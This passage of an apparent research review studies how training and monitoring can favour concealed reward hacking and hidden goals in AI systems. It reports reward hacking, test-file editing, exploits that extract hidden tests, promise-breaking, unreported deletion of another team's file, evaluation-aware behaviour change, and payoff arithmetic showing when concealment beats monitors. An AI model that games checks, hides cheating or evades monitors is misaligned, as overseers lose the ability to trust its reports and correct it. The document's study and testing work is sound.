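Mallen considers influence-seekers about as plausible as reward-seekers, even before developers train against any warning signs. An influence-seeker could develop from a schemer, which reasons that high scores serve its long-term goal. That reasoning does not affect its scores, so training may erode it and leave only the drive to be selected. The same process could instead leave a drive for reward, which makes reward-seekers more likely too. These are judgements about what training tends to favour, and nobody has measured how often either outcome occurs.

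### How removing visible failures can favour hidden ones

Developers who notice a bad goal still have to decide how to respond. Mallen describes a "triple bind" for a company that is racing its competitors and whose training keeps producing misaligned models: it can release a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race. He expects competition to push companies towards risking a model whose misalignment is hard to detect. Keeping the evaluations out of training doesn't fully solve this, because other changes to training can also make a model better at avoiding detection.

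Repeated screening can change the mix of models that developers keep, even if they never train against the results. Suppose that out of every ten training runs, one produces a model with the intended objective, one produces an influence-seeker that passes every check, and eight produce reward-seekers that each have a 5% chance of passing. If developers discard every model that fails, about 42% of the remaining models have the intended objective, 42% are influence-seekers and 17% are reward-seekers. Screening removes most of the reward-seekers but doesn't change the ratio of models with the intended objective to influence-seekers.

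Training can also favour hidden misbehaviour when there is no hidden goal. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, imagine an email agent that must negotiate a deal without disclosing private messages. They compare a version that never discloses anything with one that discloses only where nobody would notice:

- Where training would register a disclosure, both versions keep the messages private and earn the same reward.
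- Where training scores the episode but would miss a disclosure, the second version can close a deal that the first cannot, so it earns more.
- Where nobody scores the episode, neither version's behaviour affects training.

Training therefore favours the second version whenever an unnoticed violation is the only way to complete a task. The advantage grows with the reward for success.

Baum and colleagues are describing what training favours, and they do not say that every trained agent ends up this way. An agent would have to try an unnoticed disclosure before reward could reinforce it. Still, the example weakens the case that known proxies are easy to catch, because the developers know exactly what they are rewarding and their grader cannot detect the resulting failure.

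*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more reward on average, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning. More training may then make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Separate alignment training may not fix this if the agent can tell it apart from task training and follows the rules only during alignment training.

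### When a penalty stops cheating and when it hides it

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, treats a penalty for detected cheating as a form of natural selection. In his mathematical model, the penalty can restore honest work on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if the system loses less by concealing its cheating than it would from the penalty, and gains more from concealed cheating than from honest work.

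The following invented numbers show how this can happen. Success earns a reward of 1, and an agent that cheats always gets this reward, but it pays a penalty of 2 if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, and concealment costs the agent 0.2. The average payoffs are:

- Open cheating: 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.
- Concealed cheating: 1 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.6.
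- Honest work: the agent's chance of success.

Concealment meets Hochberg's first condition because the agent gives up 0.2 to avoid an average penalty of 1.4. The agent works honestly if its chance of success is above 60%, and otherwise it cheats in secret.

A larger penalty would remove the agent's incentive for this form of concealment, but it might create an incentive for a more demanding one. Suppose the agent can also hide its cheating so thoroughly that the monitor catches only 1% of it, but doing so reduces its payoff by 0.5. Suppose too that the agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks.

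| | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from open cheating | 1 | −0.6 | −7 |
| Payoff from concealed cheating | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Payoff from thoroughly concealed cheating | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Tasks on which the agent cheats | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Tasks on which the monitor catches cheating | 80% | 6% | 0.4% |

The penalties reduce the true amount of cheating by a factor of 2.5, but they reduce the monitor's count by a factor of 200. Developers who relied on the monitor would think they had almost solved the problem.

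Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one, under explicit assumptions about how accurate each is. In the example, an independent monitor that catches half of all cheating, however well hidden, would flag 50%, then 30%, then 20% of tasks. The training monitor's count would fall far more steeply, which would show that some of the cheating had become hidden.

He also analysed 266 published training runs of language models in which researchers had used probes, tools that look for signs of a behaviour in a model's internal activity. Sometimes a trained model had a low probe score despite a problem that appeared when he rescored its outputs using internal representations that training had not changed. Detecting other failures still required checking the model's behaviour.

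### Larger penalties and better alternatives

Economists who study law enforcement have long known that a large penalty can make up for infrequent inspection. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that AI developers can set penalties more freely than courts can, because developers write the agent's training objective. They find that even rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of misconduct survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which cases the developers will audit. If the agent can erase the evidence, developers have to reduce what it gains from a violation or make concealment harder. Stronger auditing also makes any remaining violations better hidden.

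Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means. They kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on how they had found the answers, though OpenAI's grader made no such check. Expecting oversight changed what the agents did, but much of the change was an attempt at concealment.

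Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a related result in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using a model of competing AI populations. In their model, penalties favour real compliance only within a middle range. Weak penalties don't discourage misbehaviour, and very strong ones can favour appearing compliant or evading control. The coding example has no such upper limit, because its monitor never penalises honest work. A limit could appear if the monitor flagged honest work more often than well-hidden cheating.

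A penalty that works in training can also be too small after release. Baum and colleagues argue that a penalty teaches an agent only that breaking a rule reduces its reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If success on a deployed task were worth 10 to the agent instead of 1, open cheating would yield 8.4 on average, even with a penalty of 2 and an 80% chance of detection.

Hochberg finds two alternatives that do not always select for concealment. The first is to withdraw the reward for cheating. In the coding example, developers could repair a faulty test so that cheating no longer passes it. Concealed cheating would then yield −0.4, which is worse than honest failure. But if they only take back the reward when the monitor catches the agent, and add no further penalty, concealed cheating yields 0.7 and open cheating yields 0.2, so the agent still has a reason to hide its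 cheating.

The other alternative is to reward honest reports that a task cannot be solved. With the original penalty of 2, a reward of 0.7 for such a report would exceed the 0.6 that the agent gets from concealed cheating on an impossible task. Developers would have to check some of these reports, because the agent might otherwise save effort by declaring difficult tasks impossible.

These alternatives are better suited to the test-passer than to the error-hider. Developers can look for and repair the faulty tests that reward the test-passer's cheating. The error-hider suppresses messages even when doing so loses reward, so there may be no reward to withdraw. Penalising the suppression can help once developers have noticed it, but they may still end up selecting variants that the monitor misses. This can happen even if the system does not understand that it is being monitored.

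## Experiments with small agents and image classifiers

Small agents and image classifiers take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them, change one feature of their environment and count the outcomes. In most of these experiments the reward is correct and the system learns to pursue something that only correlated with it, so the evidence is mainly about unknown learned goals. The experiments also help measure how useful it is to identify a wrong goal, because some repairs require knowing what the goal is and others don't. None of these systems understands that it is being tested, so the results can't be used to predict how systems that might conceal their goals would behave.

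### The coin that never moved

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents could still play the game, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

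The score alone understates this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent picked up the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. But a script that only ran and jumped to the right picked it up in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, and that more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. Other tasks need more variety in training. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

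This repair requires knowing that the coin's position misled the agent. The training record doesn't show this, because the agent reliably reaches the coin. Langosco and colleagues knew because they had fixed the coin's position themselves. The training levels already differed in layout and obstacles, and Armstrong and colleagues used 100,000 of them, but this variety didn't help because the coin's position never changed.

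Follow-up experiments suggested that the agent was trying to move right rather than reach the end wall. It was trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

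### A different seed, a different goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to seek a colour rather than a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this explanation too simple in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), after training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and testing them in over 10 million episodes.

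The researchers first redrew the objects, because shrinking the images to the agent's resolution had made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Most of 100 agents still preferred the gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and, in this case, its training levels.

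The cause seems to be how the agent receives colour. Each image is split into red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. This explains only part of the behaviour, since an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

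This suggests that listing the possible goals in advance would be difficult. A developer would probably have listed "yellow things" and "lines", but not "things that show up in the green channel". Even with a complete list, a developer could not tell which goal the next training run would produce. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A random sample of 100 of those agents would have had about a one-in-five chance of including it.

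An explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for the same model retrained with a different random seed. Developers who retrain a system to remove an unknown goal may therefore have to start their investigation again. The seed could also affect whether a system learns to exploit a known proxy, but developers can at least check the new version with the same tests that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

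### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, introduced earlier, trains the agent on levels where its regret (its shortfall from the best achievable return) is high. The program works as follows:

1. It keeps a fixed number of levels in a buffer.
2. At some steps, it draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, runs the current agent on them and estimates the agent's regret on each.
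3. At other steps, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates.
4. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates and drops the rest.
5. In a more advanced version, ACCEL, it also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training, and estimates the agent's regret on the results.

A simulated mouse might learn to run to the top left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. Its regret is then close to zero when the cheese is in the corner and large when the cheese is elsewhere. Because the buffer stores high-regret levels, it fills with levels where the cheese has been moved, even though nobody specified that corners matter.

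In theory, minimizing worst-case regret works however the mix of levels changes after release. An agent that can see each level's layout could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels. The corner-seeking mouse can't meet this bound for small ε, because its regret is large whenever the cheese is away from the corner.

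Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy goal. Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the other. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when the share was 1%. ACCEL did well in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, if the researchers gave it the exact best achievable return for each level.

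That figure is rarely available in practice, so the usual substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. If the agent has never done well on a level, the program calculates no shortfall and may drop the level, even though it would have exposed the problem. This seems to have happened in a world where the agent earned reward for opening chests but learned to collect more keys than it needed. An agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance on levels with few chests, and ACCEL with the estimated figure did worse there than ordinary training.

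The program is also limited to levels it can generate. When no training level distinguished the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create one that did. The designer of the level generator therefore has to let the cheese move, but doesn't have to know why that matters. For the same reason, the guarantee would not cover a system that behaves differently in real use if none of the generated levels resembles real use.

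Armstrong and colleagues corrected the agent's goal with a method that relies on a person recognising the right one. They used a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, which collected images, but no rewards, from 50 levels with moved coins. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, with a typical image for each. A person only had to pick the right image. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected it in 65.4%.

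### What a label for the shortcut is worth

Experiments with image classifiers measure more exactly how much it helps to know what misled a system. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average but badly on these images, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst.

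Sagawa and colleagues' method, Group DRO, uses a background label for every training image. It computes the average loss L_g(θ) for each combination *g* of bird and background, where θ are the network's parameters, and adjusts θ to minimize the largest of these losses.

*Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), does not need labels on the training images. It briefly trains an ordinary model, collects the training images that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those images. The first model's mistakes should mostly be images where the shortcut fails. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19% of the mistakes.

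Liu and colleagues report these results on Waterbirds:

| Method | Where the researchers used background labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Choosing settings | 72.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Nowhere | 62.5% |

Labelling the backgrounds of all the training images gains only about 5 points over Just Train Twice. But Just Train Twice loses 24 points if the researchers also lack background labels when they choose settings such as the length of training. For choosing these settings, 119 labelled images worked as well as the full validation set. The researchers still need to know that the background matters, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in real applications.

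Labels are not always enough, either. Sagawa and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Both networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so there was hardly any loss left for Group DRO to reduce. Stopping training early raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%.

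Newer methods have narrowed the gap. *SAGE* (2026) reports that DISC reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds without background labels, compared with 89.9% for Group DRO. The best result in its comparison, 92.9%, comes from Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on a small labelled set with equal numbers from each group. Labels can still influence the results of methods that train without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used labels to select the final version of every model, including those trained without them.

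In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used harsher conditions, with little data and very few images that broke the shortcut. They ran the methods that need labels once with true labels and once with labels from an automatic tool, which struggled with complex features and rare groups. The most consistent method needed no such labels. It alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and then a teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. As with Armstrong and colleagues' two images, the teacher has to recognise the right answer but doesn't have to name the shortcut in advance.

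A shortcut that holds in every training image is the classifier equivalent of the coin that never moved. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting scores 89.7% and Just Train Twice 86.4% when the shortcut holds in 95% of training images, but 48.2% and 61.3% when it holds in all of them. Background labels are of little use when every waterbird is on water. The most valuable thing about knowing that the background is the problem may be that someone can then photograph waterbirds on land.

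All these figures assume that the bird labels are correct. A faulty reward proxy is more like a dataset whose labels follow the background. On such a dataset, both Group DRO and Just Train Twice would teach the classifier to use the background. The figures therefore show how much it helps to identify a wrong goal when the reward is sound, but not how easily developers could correct a system that pursues a faulty reward.

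### Telling a bad model from its clean twin

In the classifier experiments above, the researchers already know the shortcut. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, tested what investigators can find when they know little or nothing about the fault. A red team trained pairs of similar models, with a hidden fault in one model of each pair, and a blue team had to identify the faulty one. The study also appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*.

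In the first round, the faulty image classifier labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The trigger worked about 90% of the time, but on ordinary pictures the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Guessing would identify the faulty model half the time. Without hints, the blue team's methods did as follows:

- Adding random noise to the pictures and comparing the drop in performance identified it 58% of the time.
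- Comparing which pixels influenced each model's answers identified it in 11 of 15 pairs, a result that guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time.
- Comparing the models' internal representations identified it in 9 of 15 pairs.
- Perturbing the models' internal activity did worse than guessing, at 43%.
- An adversarial attack, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, identified it 82% of the time.

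The adversarial attack became 100% accurate when a hint led the team to look only at trucks. It also succeeded in the second image round, but the two models in that round differed in their resistance to adversarial attacks, so the method was unusually well suited to the fault.

The attack never revealed the red triangle. The blue team could say which model to reject, but not what was wrong with it or what to change in its training. They also had a clean model for comparison and knew that exactly one of the two was faulty, advantages that developers usually lack. A developer with a single model would have to decide whether it was faulty at all.

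## Experiments that test language models for a named reward proxy

Developers can test whether a language model is pursuing its reward proxy by making two copies of it, teaching them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and checking whether the copies start to behave differently. This test doesn't require a comparison model known not to pursue the proxy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several models this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Other researchers leave the model's beliefs alone and set tasks that it can pass only by cheating, or leave a shortcut open and watch whether the model takes it.

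### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A simpler test states the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues give an example from late in o3's capability training. The user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. When the grader and the user preferred different coding styles, GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and used the user's style. It may have done so because the user preferred that style, or because it guessed that the test rewarded it.

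The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by synthetic document finetuning. Their full procedure, *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*, works as follows:

1. They choose a feature of code that has two equally good forms. For example, a Python program can build a list with a comprehension (a compact one-line form) or with a for-loop.
2. They describe two opposite worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
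3. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 invented memos, articles and papers. These describe what the party wants but never how AI models respond, because a model could simply imitate the response.
4. They finetune one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
5. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The experiments need a second party because a model that learns one party's preference may assume that others share it. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to please users might copy the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too. If the model believes that users and the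 grader disagree, it has to choose between them.

Write R(G_f, D_¬f) for the share of answers that have feature *f* when the model believes that the grader G prefers *f* and the other party D prefers the opposite. The *grader gap* is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that follows users' preferences instead has a negative gap. The gap is about zero for a model that follows neither, and also for one that did not learn the content of the documents.

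Percentage points are a poor measure when the rate of a habit is already near 0% or 100%, because the rate has little room to change. The researchers therefore also compare the log-odds of each rate R, ln(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, the nine-point difference between 90% and 99% is 2.4, slightly larger than the 50-point difference between 30% and 80%, which is 2.2.

### Checks on models with a known aim

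Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by building three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. The model trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 points when its documents set the grader against users.

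The method did less well on three other sets of coding tasks, where the user-pleaser slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think the training was at fault, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before training and the user-pleaser had learned its role least thoroughly. That explanation is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence about what a model was trained to pursue.

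For a more independent check, Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for its reward-hacking version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had a weaker tendency to hack.

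The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader's preferences in general, including its preferences about loops. A named proxy therefore has the advantage that developers may be able to detect a model's responsiveness to the grader with a harmless question about style, before they find any of the hacks it leads to. Højmark and colleagues suggest watching for a rising gap during training as an early warning, but they have not yet tested this.

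### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from o3's capability training, before any safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. For this, they finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

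The gap between the grader and each other party, averaged over all tasks, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others, and all the checkpoints come from a single training run.

A preference for single or double quotation marks does no harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the agent needs a restricted editing tool to finish its work, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. It can keep the promise and admit that it cannot finish, or break the promise and complete the task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. They broke the promise at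 these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty cut this to 9%, but the other half of the experiment suggests that the model would stay honest only while it held that belief. Without that half, the drop to 9% would look like a successful correction. A second task, in which the model has to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar pattern.

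### What the grader gap leaves out

The method compares only the parties that the experimenters name. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might care more about something they did not include, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

The method can completely miss an unlisted goal, as the hypothetical error-hider shows. One of the three coding features was whether a program catches errors and returns a fallback value or stops with a visible error. An error-hider would catch errors whatever it believed about the grader, perhaps in 97% of answers from both copies. Its grader gap would be zero, because the subtraction that isolates the grader's influence also removes any preference that both copies share. A researcher could still notice the 97%, but might well attribute it to cautious programming.

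A large gap does not show why the model wants the grader's approval, either. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, by the pseudonymous writer N8 Programs (2026), describes a training task in which Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it. The model reasoned that if it answered honestly, training would punish honesty relative to score-seeking. A model that reasons this way may seek a high score to influence its own training. The contrastive method would count it as reward-seeking, just like a model that wanted the score for its own sake. Honest tests are meant to separate the two, but they have the difficulties described earlier.

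A gap near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models did not always recall the new beliefs during complex tasks. They also worry that more capable models will notice that a belief was implanted and hide how they would otherwise have acted on it.

### Reading the model's reasoning

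Developers can also look for signs that a model is thinking about its grader. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya define *metagaming* in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters lack. For example, a model writing a safety report metagames if it starts to consider how a script will score the report.

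Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because a model can do it without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use. During o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Developers who searched the capability tests only for remarks about alignment testing would therefore have missed the rise in metagaming.

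The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, so a keyword search of the model's reasoning can miss many references to the proxy, even when the proxy is named.

Metagaming does not establish reward-seeking, since a model may think about its grader but ignore the grader when it acts. A model may also act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

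The written reasoning becomes even harder to interpret after safety training. In the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones. In another task, where the agent has to fix an unsolvable software issue, metagaming barely changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%.

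### Held-out graders

A more direct approach is to test for cheating itself, most simply by scoring the work once with the tests that the model expects and again with a held-out grader. Suppose a coding agent tries to repair 100 programs, of which 90 pass the visible tests and 75 also pass a hidden set. The 15 that pass only the visible tests may include both hacks and honest repairs that missed a case, so someone has to examine them to tell which are which.

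The hidden tests also have to stay hidden from the model. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the independent evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

A held-out grader can also be an auditor who reads the log of everything the agent did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles, where an agent passes by submitting a secret string called a flag. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models had looked up published solutions, and others had read the flag from files on the evaluation system. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only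 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a similar benchmark. The two audits measured somewhat different things, but the large gap suggests that the amount of cheating found depends heavily on how closely auditors examine the logs.

Language models can help read the logs, but they are not yet dependable. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that researchers at Meta collected 169 logs of AI research agents, marked the commands the agents used to cheat, and asked other models to find them. A log contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that were cheats with the share of cheats that the model flagged, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything. The models were asked to look for reward hacking specifically, and finding signs of a goal that nobody has described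 would presumably be harder.

Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. In experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The institute ran each model 475 times in its cybersecurity tests. The cheating rates included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

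### Impossible tasks and open shortcuts

Tasks that can't be completed honestly let testers distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. Højmark and colleagues used such tasks to check that Redwood's models still hacked after finetuning. They added a test that no honest program could pass to each coding problem, so they could tell that an agent had cheated if it passed every test, without reading its code. The drawback is that these tasks are strange, and an agent that works out that the test is impossible has some reason to suspect that the testers are watching for what it does next.

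Testers can instead plant a shortcut in an ordinary task, which makes the task a *honeypot*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to a standard set of terminal and coding tasks, so that a program can identify cheating automatically. The study also varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, to test whether a warning works against exploits it does not cover. Efroni calls these exploits "unknown unknowns", but they are unknown only to the person who writes the warning, since the experimenter planted them.

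A warning can change how a model cheats. In the study that Kouremetis describes, the harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation system, and four models cheated more. Testers who counted only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

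A model's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Some agents may have taken this as permission to cheat. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. A model that passes a honeypot alone may therefore still cheat in a team.

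All these designs detect a test-passer by using a gap between the visible tests and the intended work. The error-hider would probably look honest, because it would fail the impossible test and ignore a planted shortcut unrelated to error messages. A held-out grader would expose it only if one of the hidden tests checked that the program raised an error when it should.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

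The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of reward-hacking rates in December 2026. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

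According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

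An average cheating rate can hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. Across 25 scenarios, a model could average 0.8% by cheating in one run in 125 in every scenario, or by cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the others. A model with the second pattern would be much easier to diagnose and, depending on the scenario, perhaps more dangerous to release.

Gray Swan's idea of cheating includes gaming a score, but also crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache (a store of files that several teams reuse). It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed, and finished without reporting this. The agent may have wanted a high score, or it may have learned to clear space without regard for other people. A test like this can therefore also catch an unknown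 learned goal, if the goal causes a kind of damage that the testers thought to check for.

### One added line

A small experiment from November 2026 gives a reason to be careful when interpreting low rates of shortcut-taking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot with and without one extra line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%.

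The drop could have several causes. A reward-seeker would stop cheating because it expected the benchmark to penalize cheating. A model that wants to do what its users intend might take the line as a hint that shortcuts are not allowed. A model with some other goal might behave well to avoid retraining. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes. Teaching two copies of Fable 5.2 opposite beliefs about what such benchmarks reward might show whether the model follows the grader, but not why.

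The author warns that the work took only a couple of days and is very tentative. Cost limited the work to one change of wording, which the author chose because it had been the most informative in earlier tests. The post's original title called the model "very, very paranoid", but the author removed that phrase after a reader's comment raised doubts.

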